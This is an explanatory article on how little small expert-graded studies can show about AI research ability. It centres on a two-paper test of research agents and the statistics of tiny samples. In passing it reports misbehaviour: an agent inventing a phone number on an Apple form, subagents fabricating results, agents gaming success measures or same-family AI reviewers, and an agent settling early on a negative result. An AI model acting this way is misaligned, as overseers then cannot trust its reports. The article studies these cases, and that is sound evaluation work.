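# Limits of small evaluation studies of AI capability

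## Why do researchers judge AI capability from a handful of cases?

Most tests of AI capability work like a school exam. Researchers collect dozens or hundreds of tasks into a benchmark, and a program counts how many the system gets right. This format does not suit some abilities, such as original research, because open questions have no known answers to check against. Many people want to measure this ability because many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. So some researchers have turned to studies of a few long tasks, sometimes a single one, in which experts judge the work.

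A hotel manager who wants to know whether a new pastry chef can make wedding cakes faces a small version of the problem researchers face when testing an AI model, and most of the same terms apply. If she orders a lemon cake, that order is one *case*. Each complete attempt at the cake is a *run*. Three runs of the lemon cake are still one case, because a chef who happens to be good with lemon will do well all three times. The *scaffold* is the kitchen, tools, recipe cards and daily routine. For an AI model, it is the software that provides tools, memory, instructions and a working loop, and a model that works through many steps on its own inside such software is an *agent*. *Elicitation* is the manager's effort to get the chef's best work, such as providing a better oven or allowing a second try after a cake collapses. The *evaluator* is whoever tastes and grades the cake. The *experimenter*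 is the manager, who chose the cake, set the budget and will decide what the result means. If she also grades the cake, she is an evaluator too. *Blinding* means keeping the evaluator from knowing who baked the cake.

### Scoring by program

The cheapest way to test research ability is to use only *verifiable tasks*, whose results a program can score against a fixed measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists more than twenty tests and experiments of this kind. For example, RE-Bench sets seven machine-learning engineering problems under a time limit, and MLE-bench tests agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Anyone can repeat such a test, and another hundred runs take only more computing time.

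In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a system of agents that takes a research problem, sets up the best existing methods for comparison and searches for a better one. They ran it on 107 problems from recent papers at leading venues, and it beat the best human result on 86 of them, with an average relative gain of 25.2%. No panel of experts could read 107 research projects closely. But in each project, people had already found a problem worth working on and published a number to beat. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, optimizing a metric cannot lead an agent to choose good hypotheses or to see that an approach has failed and the project should start over.

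A program can also try to grade the finished paper. Nam and colleagues used AI reviewers, which gave the system's papers higher average ratings than human-authored ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that the reviewing model usually comes from the same family as the model that wrote the paper, so the writing model can game the check.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested their own automated reviewer on conference papers whose acceptance decisions they knew. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it reached a balanced accuracy of 66%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of acceptable papers a reviewer accepts and the share of unacceptable papers it rejects.) Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.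 But the humans accepted 17% of the papers that should have been rejected and rejected 52% of those that should have been accepted, while the program's error rates were the reverse. Because it accepts about half of the papers that should be rejected, the program is not much help in judging whether an AI system's papers are any good.

### Blind peer review

Researchers can also submit AI-written papers to a conference or workshop, where the ordinary reviewers judge them under the same conditions as everyone else's. This lets researchers evaluate open-ended work.

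The best-known example is the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the successful manuscript after review, as agreed in advance.

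The workshop that accepted the paper took 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of their three papers met the main conference's bar. They had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system *can* produce such a paper, but it leaves open how many of its papers a reader would have to go through to find one.

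The problem gets worse when developers are less careful. Kirgis and colleagues note that generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. They also doubt that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question will find out whether a result is correct, new and useful.

Publishing everything addresses the first of these complaints. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all 166 papers that their automated research system wrote in its first public deployment, including the weak ones. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, so most of the output was reviewed, but each reviewed paper received only about two reviews on average. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the study, so they were helping to evaluate their own experiment.

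### Open-world evaluations

The remaining option is to have experts grade only a few cases and spend a lot of time on each. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) coined the term *open-world evaluation* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for tests of AI on long, realistic tasks, run a few times and judged by close reading instead of automatic scoring. Typically the agent works in a real setting, with live users or services, on something that would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when it hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators rely mainly on the agent's logs, the full record of its actions. No single feature decides whether a test qualifies, and some qualifying tests ran in a closed environment.

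Studying a case in depth takes a lot of time and can cost a lot of money. Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote them grade its attempts. They explain that they could study only two papers because the grading required experts on each question and took days of their time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the same project also spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Running the agents can be expensive too. It cost about $20,000 when Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic had agents build a C compiler (a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions).

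Kapoor and colleagues argue that such small samples are worth having because benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a system can do. They can overstate it because any task specific enough for a program to score is also specific enough to train on, and because test questions leak into training data. They can understate it because an agent that could do the job may fail when a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, or when a button does not respond. A person can step in to fix such problems when there is one task, but not when there are hundreds.

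Kapoor and colleagues base their case on the difference between average and best performance. They say large samples are necessary only for estimating an average. A government or company that wants early warning needs to know what an agent can do with good support and a generous budget, because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions today may soon be common. For that purpose, one success is valuable because it proves that the thing is possible. Kapoor and colleagues concede that one success is little guide to a typical attempt, and that a few runs cannot rank one model against another. The argument is also weaker for failures. An agent that fails once might have succeeded with a better scaffold or on the next try, so a single failure does not establish the limit of what it can do.

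Their survey of ten earlier open-world evaluations, from February 2025 to March 2026, shows what this evidence looks like. In one, Anthropic's model Claude played the video game Pokémon Red on a public stream and spent about 80 hours stuck on one level. Carlini's compiler could handle the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines of code, bug fixes began to break working features. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. In another project, two agents tried to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. Both gamed the measure of success when left alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

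The experiments' costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to task difficulty. Often the only account of an experiment came from the people who ran it. Almost every experiment lacked something basic, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, or public logs.

#### The iPhone app

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is the same group's attempt to run such tests regularly and with better records. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as a collaboration of 17 researchers from academia, government, civil society and industry. For the first case, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They meant the programming to be easy and wanted to see whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review process outside its control.

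The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold, OpenClaw, with its own Mac virtual machine and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer programme. It had two dry runs before a single real one. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes at first.

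Kapoor and colleagues count five human interventions. They consider one avoidable because the agent lost track of login details it had already received. The other four resulted from Apple's rules or technical problems, including a scaffold crash. The team acknowledges that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem rather than an agent failure was a judgement call.

Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking. Nobody stepped in, so this was not counted as an intervention, and the team found it only in a later reading of the logs. The team's instructions may have contributed, because they told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

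The result is still informative because an agent got an app through a real approval process almost unaided. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing that spammers might soon do the same in bulk. However, one run on one app doesn't show how often the agent would succeed across fifty different apps.

### Random error and bias

Studies like these can mislead in three ways. When there are few cases, luck can decide the result. Evaluators who know that an AI did the work, or who have their own answer to the question, may grade it differently than they would the same work by an unknown colleague. And the experimenters choose the task, scaffold and budget and interpret the logs, so their expectations can shape what they find.

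The first of these is mostly *random error*: it pushes some verdicts up and others down, and it tends to cancel out as cases accumulate. The other two are sources of *bias*, which pushes verdicts the same way each time and does not cancel. In the simplest model, every verdict is the true quality of the work, plus a constant bias $b$, plus random scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ independent cases then misses the truth by $b$ plus a random amount whose typical size is

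$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators score papers on a six-point scale, their scores have a standard deviation of one point, and knowing that an AI wrote a paper lowers their scores by half a point. The random error in the average score is typically about 0.7 points with two cases, which is more than the bias, and 0.1 points with a hundred. The bias stays at half a point, so the larger study would have a narrow margin of error around a score that is too low. Blinding the evaluators would remove the bias, but it would not reduce the random error in a study with two cases.

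The AI Scientist's workshop trial had both problems. If the workshop accepted AI-written papers at its usual rate of 70%, it would still accept at most one paper from a batch of three about one time in five, so one acceptance out of three is very weak evidence about whether the system's papers were worse than the rest. Submitting thirty papers would have considerably reduced this random error. But the team picked its three papers by hand, and if it had picked thirty the same way, the acceptance rate would still have described the hand-picked papers and not the system's usual output.

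## What did the two-paper test of AI research agents do and find?

Kirgis and colleagues published their two-paper test in July 2026 and revised it in August. They call it a *shadow evaluation* because the agent shadows the original study without seeing the paper. Both original papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions and not yet public, so the agents could not have looked up the findings or learned them in training. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference and gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

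### The two questions

One question, from a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the *personas* of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as cheerfulness or caution. Further training on formal text, for example, changes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The difference between the old and new weights can serve as a direction, and moving the weights further in that direction should make the model more formal. The agent had to find out whether such directions could work as a coordinate system for personas. Under the brief, it had to produce a way to shift traits through the weights, evidence on whether the traits were independent and could be combined, and at least one test of their effect on behaviour the agent had not trained for.

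The other question came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three coauthors, and concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. A hospital might give such a model the records and diagnoses of past patients and ask it to diagnose new ones. If the new patients differ from the old, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data, such as a switch of units. The detector had to work without the new patients' true diagnoses. It also had to use something specific to these models, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on an ordinary model.

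The original authors wrote the briefs without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Both main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the iPhone app experiment. Each agent had six days, a Linux machine, open web access, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model and further credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs). It could delegate work to *subagents*, separate instances of the model with a clean context. One subagent served as a referee that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The team also told the agents to send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

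### What the agents produced

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours, when a quick test gave some basic positive results. It had planned to show that traits carry over to behaviour outside the training. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim and used its GPUs to confirm the negative finding on other models. The AI referee gave the agent's first draft 3 out of 10. The agent responded with stronger experiments, one of which compared its method with a rival given the same amount of training and overturned the paper's main claim. On the last day, the agent tried a new method in a nine-hour test, but that method also failed.

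The agent working on TabPFN considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying again it set out to argue that no detector of the required kind could work. The paper received a weak reject in all ten rounds of AI review, and the agent revised the same paper each time.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They debugged rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers, and the only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw. The literature reviews impressed both evaluators, who also noticed that the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also thought one minor finding was significant. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that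 a model could pick up the style of such answers without the broader misbehaviour.

The agents were also fairly honest. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's negative conclusion, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues looked for *reward hacking*, meaning hiding or misrepresenting evidence to make a paper look stronger, and found no significant cases.

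The evaluators filled in a form modelled on the NeurIPS one:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Evaluator's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Africa's main objection to the personas paper was that it gave no reason to work with weights, since the rival method did just as well on equal terms. The agent had picked the paper's five main traits by hand and measured them mostly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on text full of such words could score well without changing in any deeper way.

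In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper proposed a simpler detector instead, which he judged to be either an existing method or part of one. The detector beat two established ones on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

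Both reviews criticized the writing. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The personas paper had no charts of results in its main text and cited 16 works, while the human authors' version had 15 visualizations and 52 references.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes in the logs:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
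2. They responded to criticism of the research design with caveats and narrower claims, not with a better design.
3. They never abandoned a failing project and started again, although they could have handed the question to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts.
4. They managed their resources badly. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, gives figures of $1,130 and $1,235 for the two runs, well under half the budget. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again.
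5. They drifted away from their instructions on page limits, exploration time and outside reviews.

### The rerun with another model

To check whether OpenClaw was holding the model back, the team gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and money. If the agent stopped early, an outer loop gave it a new AI review and made it continue.

This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent only a few hundred dollars on writing the paper, which had misformatted figures and no appendices. The experiments were again too small to provide much evidence. However, the agent found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, where the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts, and it reported its negative result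 openly.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly every failure mode. This makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenClaw or Claude explains the whole result. But the people who listed the failures also judged whether the rerun matched them, and the categories are broad. For example, spending too little and spending everything too soon both count as poor resource awareness. The team also reports no expert score for the rerun.

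### The evaluators' position

The team counted five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and the rerun. It had also tried GPT-5.3 Codex in an early pilot but dropped the model because it could not use the scaffold effectively. All five runs used the same two questions, so there were only two cases. Experts scored only the two main papers, and each paper received one written review. Two rejections are consistent with a wide range of success rates.

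The evaluators knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have changed the grading. The evaluators were also coauthors of the study. According to the contribution statement, Africa, Voudouris, Nguyen and Stephan Rabanser reviewed the agents' papers. Rabanser, a coauthor of the original TabPFN paper, also belonged to the five-person core team that designed and conducted the experiments. In a survey before the runs, Africa and Voudouris had forecast how likely an agent was to produce a paper its evaluators would accept.

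Africa's review shows how an evaluator's own answer can affect the grading. In an aside that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". He thought the point included a space of personas that developers could search when training future models, which the brief had not asked for. A reader with no paper of his own could have raised Africa's formal objections, such as the one about the word-counting measure, but it would be hard to keep the comparison with his own paper entirely out of the overall score.

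Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent tested had also failed in his own work. So he confirmed the agent's observations but rejected the general claim it based on them. An ordinary conference reviewer might not have known enough to separate the observations from the claim.

The AI referees provide a partial comparison, because they had no paper of their own to defend. They raised many of the same problems as the experts, including the hand-picked traits and the sweeping claim drawn from six signals. But the agents' own referees mostly returned "weak reject", while the experts returned "reject" and "strong reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues take this to mean that the AI reviews were too generous. That is plausible, given what the experts found, but the same gap would appear if the experts had been too harsh.

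The team admits that it cannot tell whether the AI referees recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad. The same problem applies to the human evaluators, because nobody gave them a good paper on the same question, written by a person or a machine, to see whether they would accept it.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, notes that the evaluators in the two-paper study graded the attempts only after they were submitted. The NeurIPS form gave the evaluators general criteria, and the briefs listed what each agent should deliver. But each evaluator had to decide, after reading the agent's paper, how much progress on the question would earn a 3 or a 4.

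### The team's choices

Kirgis and colleagues write that such a study needs judgement at every step. For example, they chose two questions that they thought were representative of empirical work at a top conference, but acknowledge that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. They chose Opus 4.8 after trying models from two companies. They could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

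Several decisions favoured the agents. The original deadline was 120 hours. The agents submitted drafts with reports in which they rated their own papers "weak reject" and described what they would do with more time. The team then gave them a sixth day because it wanted to see the best they could do. It also found the submitted papers inscrutable and asked for a more readable rewrite. Extending a deadline after a disappointing result would be a serious problem in a study that reported success. Here the agents failed despite the extra help, which makes the rejections somewhat more convincing.

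The pilots are harder to assess. They used the same two questions with the model's reasoning mode off, and the core team judged the papers too poor to send to the evaluators. Sending them would probably have produced two more rejections, but it would also have helped check the grading by showing whether the evaluators gave lower grades to papers the team considered clearly worse.

Session crashes may also have hurt the agents' performance. OpenClaw conflicted with the way Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, which caused the crashes. The team's patch restarted the agent with a pointer to its project files and a short summary of the error, but the agent lost part of its working context each time. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run.

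Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two runs had very different numbers of restarts but similar failures and papers of similar quality. This is weak evidence, because the run with more restarts got the lower score, and with two runs on different questions nobody can tell whether the restarts contributed. Forgotten instructions are also what one would expect from an agent that keeps losing its context. The Codex rerun is better evidence for their view, since it used a different scaffold and still produced a weak paper.

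Each agent also had to deliver a paper, even if it had found nothing worth publishing, whereas a human researcher could have put the project aside or told a supervisor that the idea had failed. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative-results paper. The score therefore doesn't show whether that agent could have recognised that it had nothing to submit. The team does argue that a person would probably have changed course earlier, while there was still time to try something else.

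The original authors had much more time than the agents, and their training runs used far more GPU hours. But each agent had to answer only one question from the original paper, and the budget followed the authors' estimate of what that would take. Neither main run used up its computing budget, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, not to their number. This defence of the test is weaker for the rerun, which did run out of money.

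### Forecasts and declared views

Before the experiments, the team surveyed twelve collaborators who worked on AI research, evaluation or policy. They knew the details of the scaffold, but the survey did not include the two research questions, though Africa and Voudouris came from the team behind one of the questions. The median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. Two collaborators estimated 10% or less, and one estimated 95%.

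The forecasters were right about some of the weaknesses. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure, and ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, which did not happen. Seven expected selective reporting of results, but the team found no significant case of it.

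The forecasters also gave a median 60% chance that an agent would meet a more moderate standard, either by answering the question in a novel and defensible way or by impressing the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper. It is debatable whether the agents met this standard. They did not answer the questions, but their literature reviews impressed both evaluators, and Kirgis and colleagues give no clear verdict. The survey would have tested the forecasters better if it had specified in advance whether such cases counted.

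Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of their team are publicly known for thinking it unlikely that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. They write that this view could affect both the study's design and their interpretation of it, and that they may have noticed failures in the logs more readily when they expected them.

The coauthors disagreed about how to interpret the logs. The core team describes a lack of creativity and judgement, while some coauthors see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent sticks with an early conclusion. Some collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result came close to reward hacking. The team's narrower definition of reward hacking excluded this behavior, so the finding that the agents behaved honestly depends partly on that definition.

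Kirgis and colleagues defend the design by arguing that there is no unbiased way to run such an evaluation. Benchmarks are more objective in some respects, but only because they restrict the questions researchers can ask. To limit bias, the team included people with different expectations, disclosed its views, recorded every intervention and released its materials so that others could check the interpretation. It also invited sceptics of its conclusions to help design future studies.

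Releasing the materials is probably the best of these remedies, because outside experts can then grade the papers themselves. But at first the team did this fully for only one of the two papers. The original TabPFN paper was still unpublished when the study came out, so the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. Outsiders could examine the personas paper, which scored 2, but had to rely on Nguyen's review of the TabPFN paper, which scored 1.

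### Criticism of the scaffold

The main published objection is that the study tested OpenClaw as much as it tested Claude. Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist and now works at the startup Recursive Superintelligence, made a version of this objection in a *Nature* news story, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Lu called the study an interesting and very good data point, but he thought the team had given the agents too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold, like the AI Scientist's, would easily have fixed some of the problems.

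He is surely right about some of them. A simple program can reject a paper longer than nine pages, or keep an agent from writing until it has explored for two days. The team did set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, but it let a subagent waive the minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient. A stricter scaffold would have enforced the minimum. Many of the collaborators had similar doubts before the runs. When asked whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to meet the moderate standard, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

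It is less clear that guardrails would have produced good research. The outer loop in Codex was a guardrail against stopping early, but the agent in that run spent its money too fast instead. After the pilots, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the underlying problems. Neither attempt rules out a much better scaffold, particularly since Kirgis and colleagues admit that they put less work into the Codex setup than into the main one. It is safest to treat the scores as results for particular pairings of a model and a scaffold, as they stood in mid-2026.

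According to Huxiu, Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's two lead authors, acknowledged to *Nature* that he is sceptical about AI, but said the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and had even extended the deadline. He also said the team was testing better models, improving the scaffold and collecting more papers. On November 10, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still called the two rejections "our first results". They promised to repeat the test regularly with better models and scaffolds, but reported no new results.

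## How much can two, five or eleven cases show?

Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of writing an acceptable paper on any question of a certain kind, and its result on one question doesn't affect the next. It fails on one question with probability $1-p$ and on $n$ questions in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were high, a row of failures would be very unlikely, so failures put an upper limit on $p$. By convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would produce such a poor result less than 5% of the time. The limit is where the probability is exactly 5%:

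$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For two failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 78%. An agent that correctly answers three questions out of four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time, so the two rejections that Kirgis and colleagues report do not quite rule out an agent that good.

| Cases, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 30% | New estimate for someone who expected 30% |
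|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% | 20% |
| 11 | 24% | 2% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | under 0.01% | 8% |

The 30% in the third column is the median forecast from the team's survey. If that forecast was right, two failures would still happen about half the time, so they are very weak evidence against it, though eleven failures would have been strong evidence.

The last column uses Bayesian statistics, which starts from a *prior* (what someone believed before the study) and updates it with the data. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a success rate. Beta(3, 7) has an average of 30% and carries the same weight as ten earlier cases with three successes. Each new failure adds one to the second number, so two failures give Beta(3, 9), whose average is 3/12, or 25%. The 95% range barely moves, from 7–60% to 6–52%. If the 30% was little more than a guess, with the weight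 of only two earlier cases, the same two failures lower the estimate to 15%.

Two cases can still be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. One collaborator gave the agents a 95% chance of success, and at that rate two failures in a row would have a 1 in 400 chance.

### Several runs on one question

The five runs of the two-paper test covered only two questions, and a second attempt at a question adds less information than a new question would. Counting the runs as five cases would lower the upper limit from 78% to 45%, which would overstate what the test shows.

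The usual correction depends on the correlation $\rho$ between runs on the same question. It is 0 if one run's result is no help in predicting another's, and 1 if all runs on a question always end the same way. With $n$ runs in total and $m$ runs per question, the average result is as precise as it would be with

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Five runs on two questions make $m = 2.5$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, they count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3 cases. Even that is generous to the two-paper test, because experts graded only two of the five runs.

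In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran several models up to 64 times per question on GAIA and FRAMES, two benchmarks that require agents to search, reason and use tools. They measured the share of the variation in results that came from differences between questions, which equals $\rho$. It ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77, so 0.8 is slightly higher than any value they found. With a $\rho$ of 0.5 the five runs would count as 2.9 cases, and with 0.3 as 3.4. However, the benchmark questions had short answers and a two-minute time limit. Results on week-long research projects could be more or less consistent, and the five runs also differed in model and settings, which probably lowers the correlation.

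Adding runs of the same questions soon stops helping. With two questions and a $\rho$ of 0.8, the effective sample size can never exceed 2.5, however many runs are added. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which question difficulty is evenly spread from impossible to trivial. Running every question twice removes a third of the variance in the average score. More reruns can remove at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

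### Why the usual error bars fail

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that article because most reports of model evaluations gave a bare score and put the highest number in bold. He proposed treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The central limit theorem then applies: the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ answers is correct, the 95% interval is

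$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

Miller also showed how to widen the interval when questions come in groups. On DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage of text, this correction tripled the standard error.

This was an improvement for tests with thousands of questions, but it doesn't work with two. Only three results are possible. If the agent fails both times, the expression under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. If it succeeds both times, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. One success and one failure give an interval from −19% to 119%.

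In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 20,000 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100, with known true success rates, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The standard intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, also did poorly. It always fails when every observed result is a failure, because every new sample then consists only of failures.

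Two simple replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, worked well at all four sizes. The Wilson interval is an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After two failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 66% and the Bayesian one from 1% to 71%. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious, runs from 0% to 84%. (The 78% in the table above is lower because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.) The upper limits from these sound methods differ by as much as 18 points, so the exact figure from any one of them deserves little weight.

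In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran similar simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results and warns against the bootstrap. The article's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for two, five or eleven cases.

#### Hierarchical models

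None of these simple intervals handles repeated runs. Newer work often uses *hierarchical* models, in which each question has its own success rate and these rates scatter around an overall one. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend Bayesian versions even for evaluations with 20 or fewer data points. Their main advantage is *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for each group of tasks towards the other groups, more strongly when the group has less data. If an agent does well on nine groups and fails its only attempt in a tenth, the model therefore estimates its success rate in the tenth as higher than 0%.

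Bowyer and colleagues tried several methods on grouped questions, and only a hierarchical Bayesian model gave reliable intervals at every sample size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. NIST, the US standards institute, found that well-specified hierarchical models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but need more assumptions.

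Those assumptions strongly affect the result when there are only two questions. In the grouped model of Bowyer and colleagues, with $\rho$ fixed at 0.8 and all overall success rates treated as equally likely beforehand, two failures on two questions give an upper limit of 63%. Five failures on the same two questions, three on one and two on the other, give 60%, while five failures on five separate questions give 39%. Three extra runs therefore lower the limit by three points, and three extra questions would have lowered it by 24. The model thus keeps an analyst from counting five runs as five cases. But the value of $\rho$ was assumed. An analyst cannot learn from two questions how much questions in general differ, and Arawjo notes that such models are hard to fit to small samples.

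### Exaggerated successes

So far the problem has been a study that finds nothing. A small study that does find an effect tends to exaggerate it.

Suppose a new scaffold raises experts' scores by half a point on a six-point scale. Scores for individual papers have a standard deviation of one point, and researchers compare five papers written with the scaffold to five written without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.63 points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 1.24 points. An observed improvement would therefore have to be at least about two and a half times the true one to be significant. About one study in eight would get a significant result, and the average difference in those studies would be about 1.5 points, three times the true improvement.

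Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor of three the *exaggeration ratio*. They also warn about *sign errors*, in which a significant result points the wrong way. In this example, about 2% of significant results would do so. They recommend calculating both risks before and after a study, using an outside estimate of the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these figures do not help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size instead. The two papers disagree about the best remedy, but exaggeration follows mathematically whenever people pay attention only to results above a threshold.

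Most of the measurements come from neuroscience. In 2013, Button and colleagues used 48 meta-analyses covering 730 studies to estimate *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects a real effect. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* reports that their median estimate for brain-imaging studies was 8%. A later reanalysis, *Power-up*, found that power varied widely between subfields, which a single median hid, and that not all subfields had adequate power.

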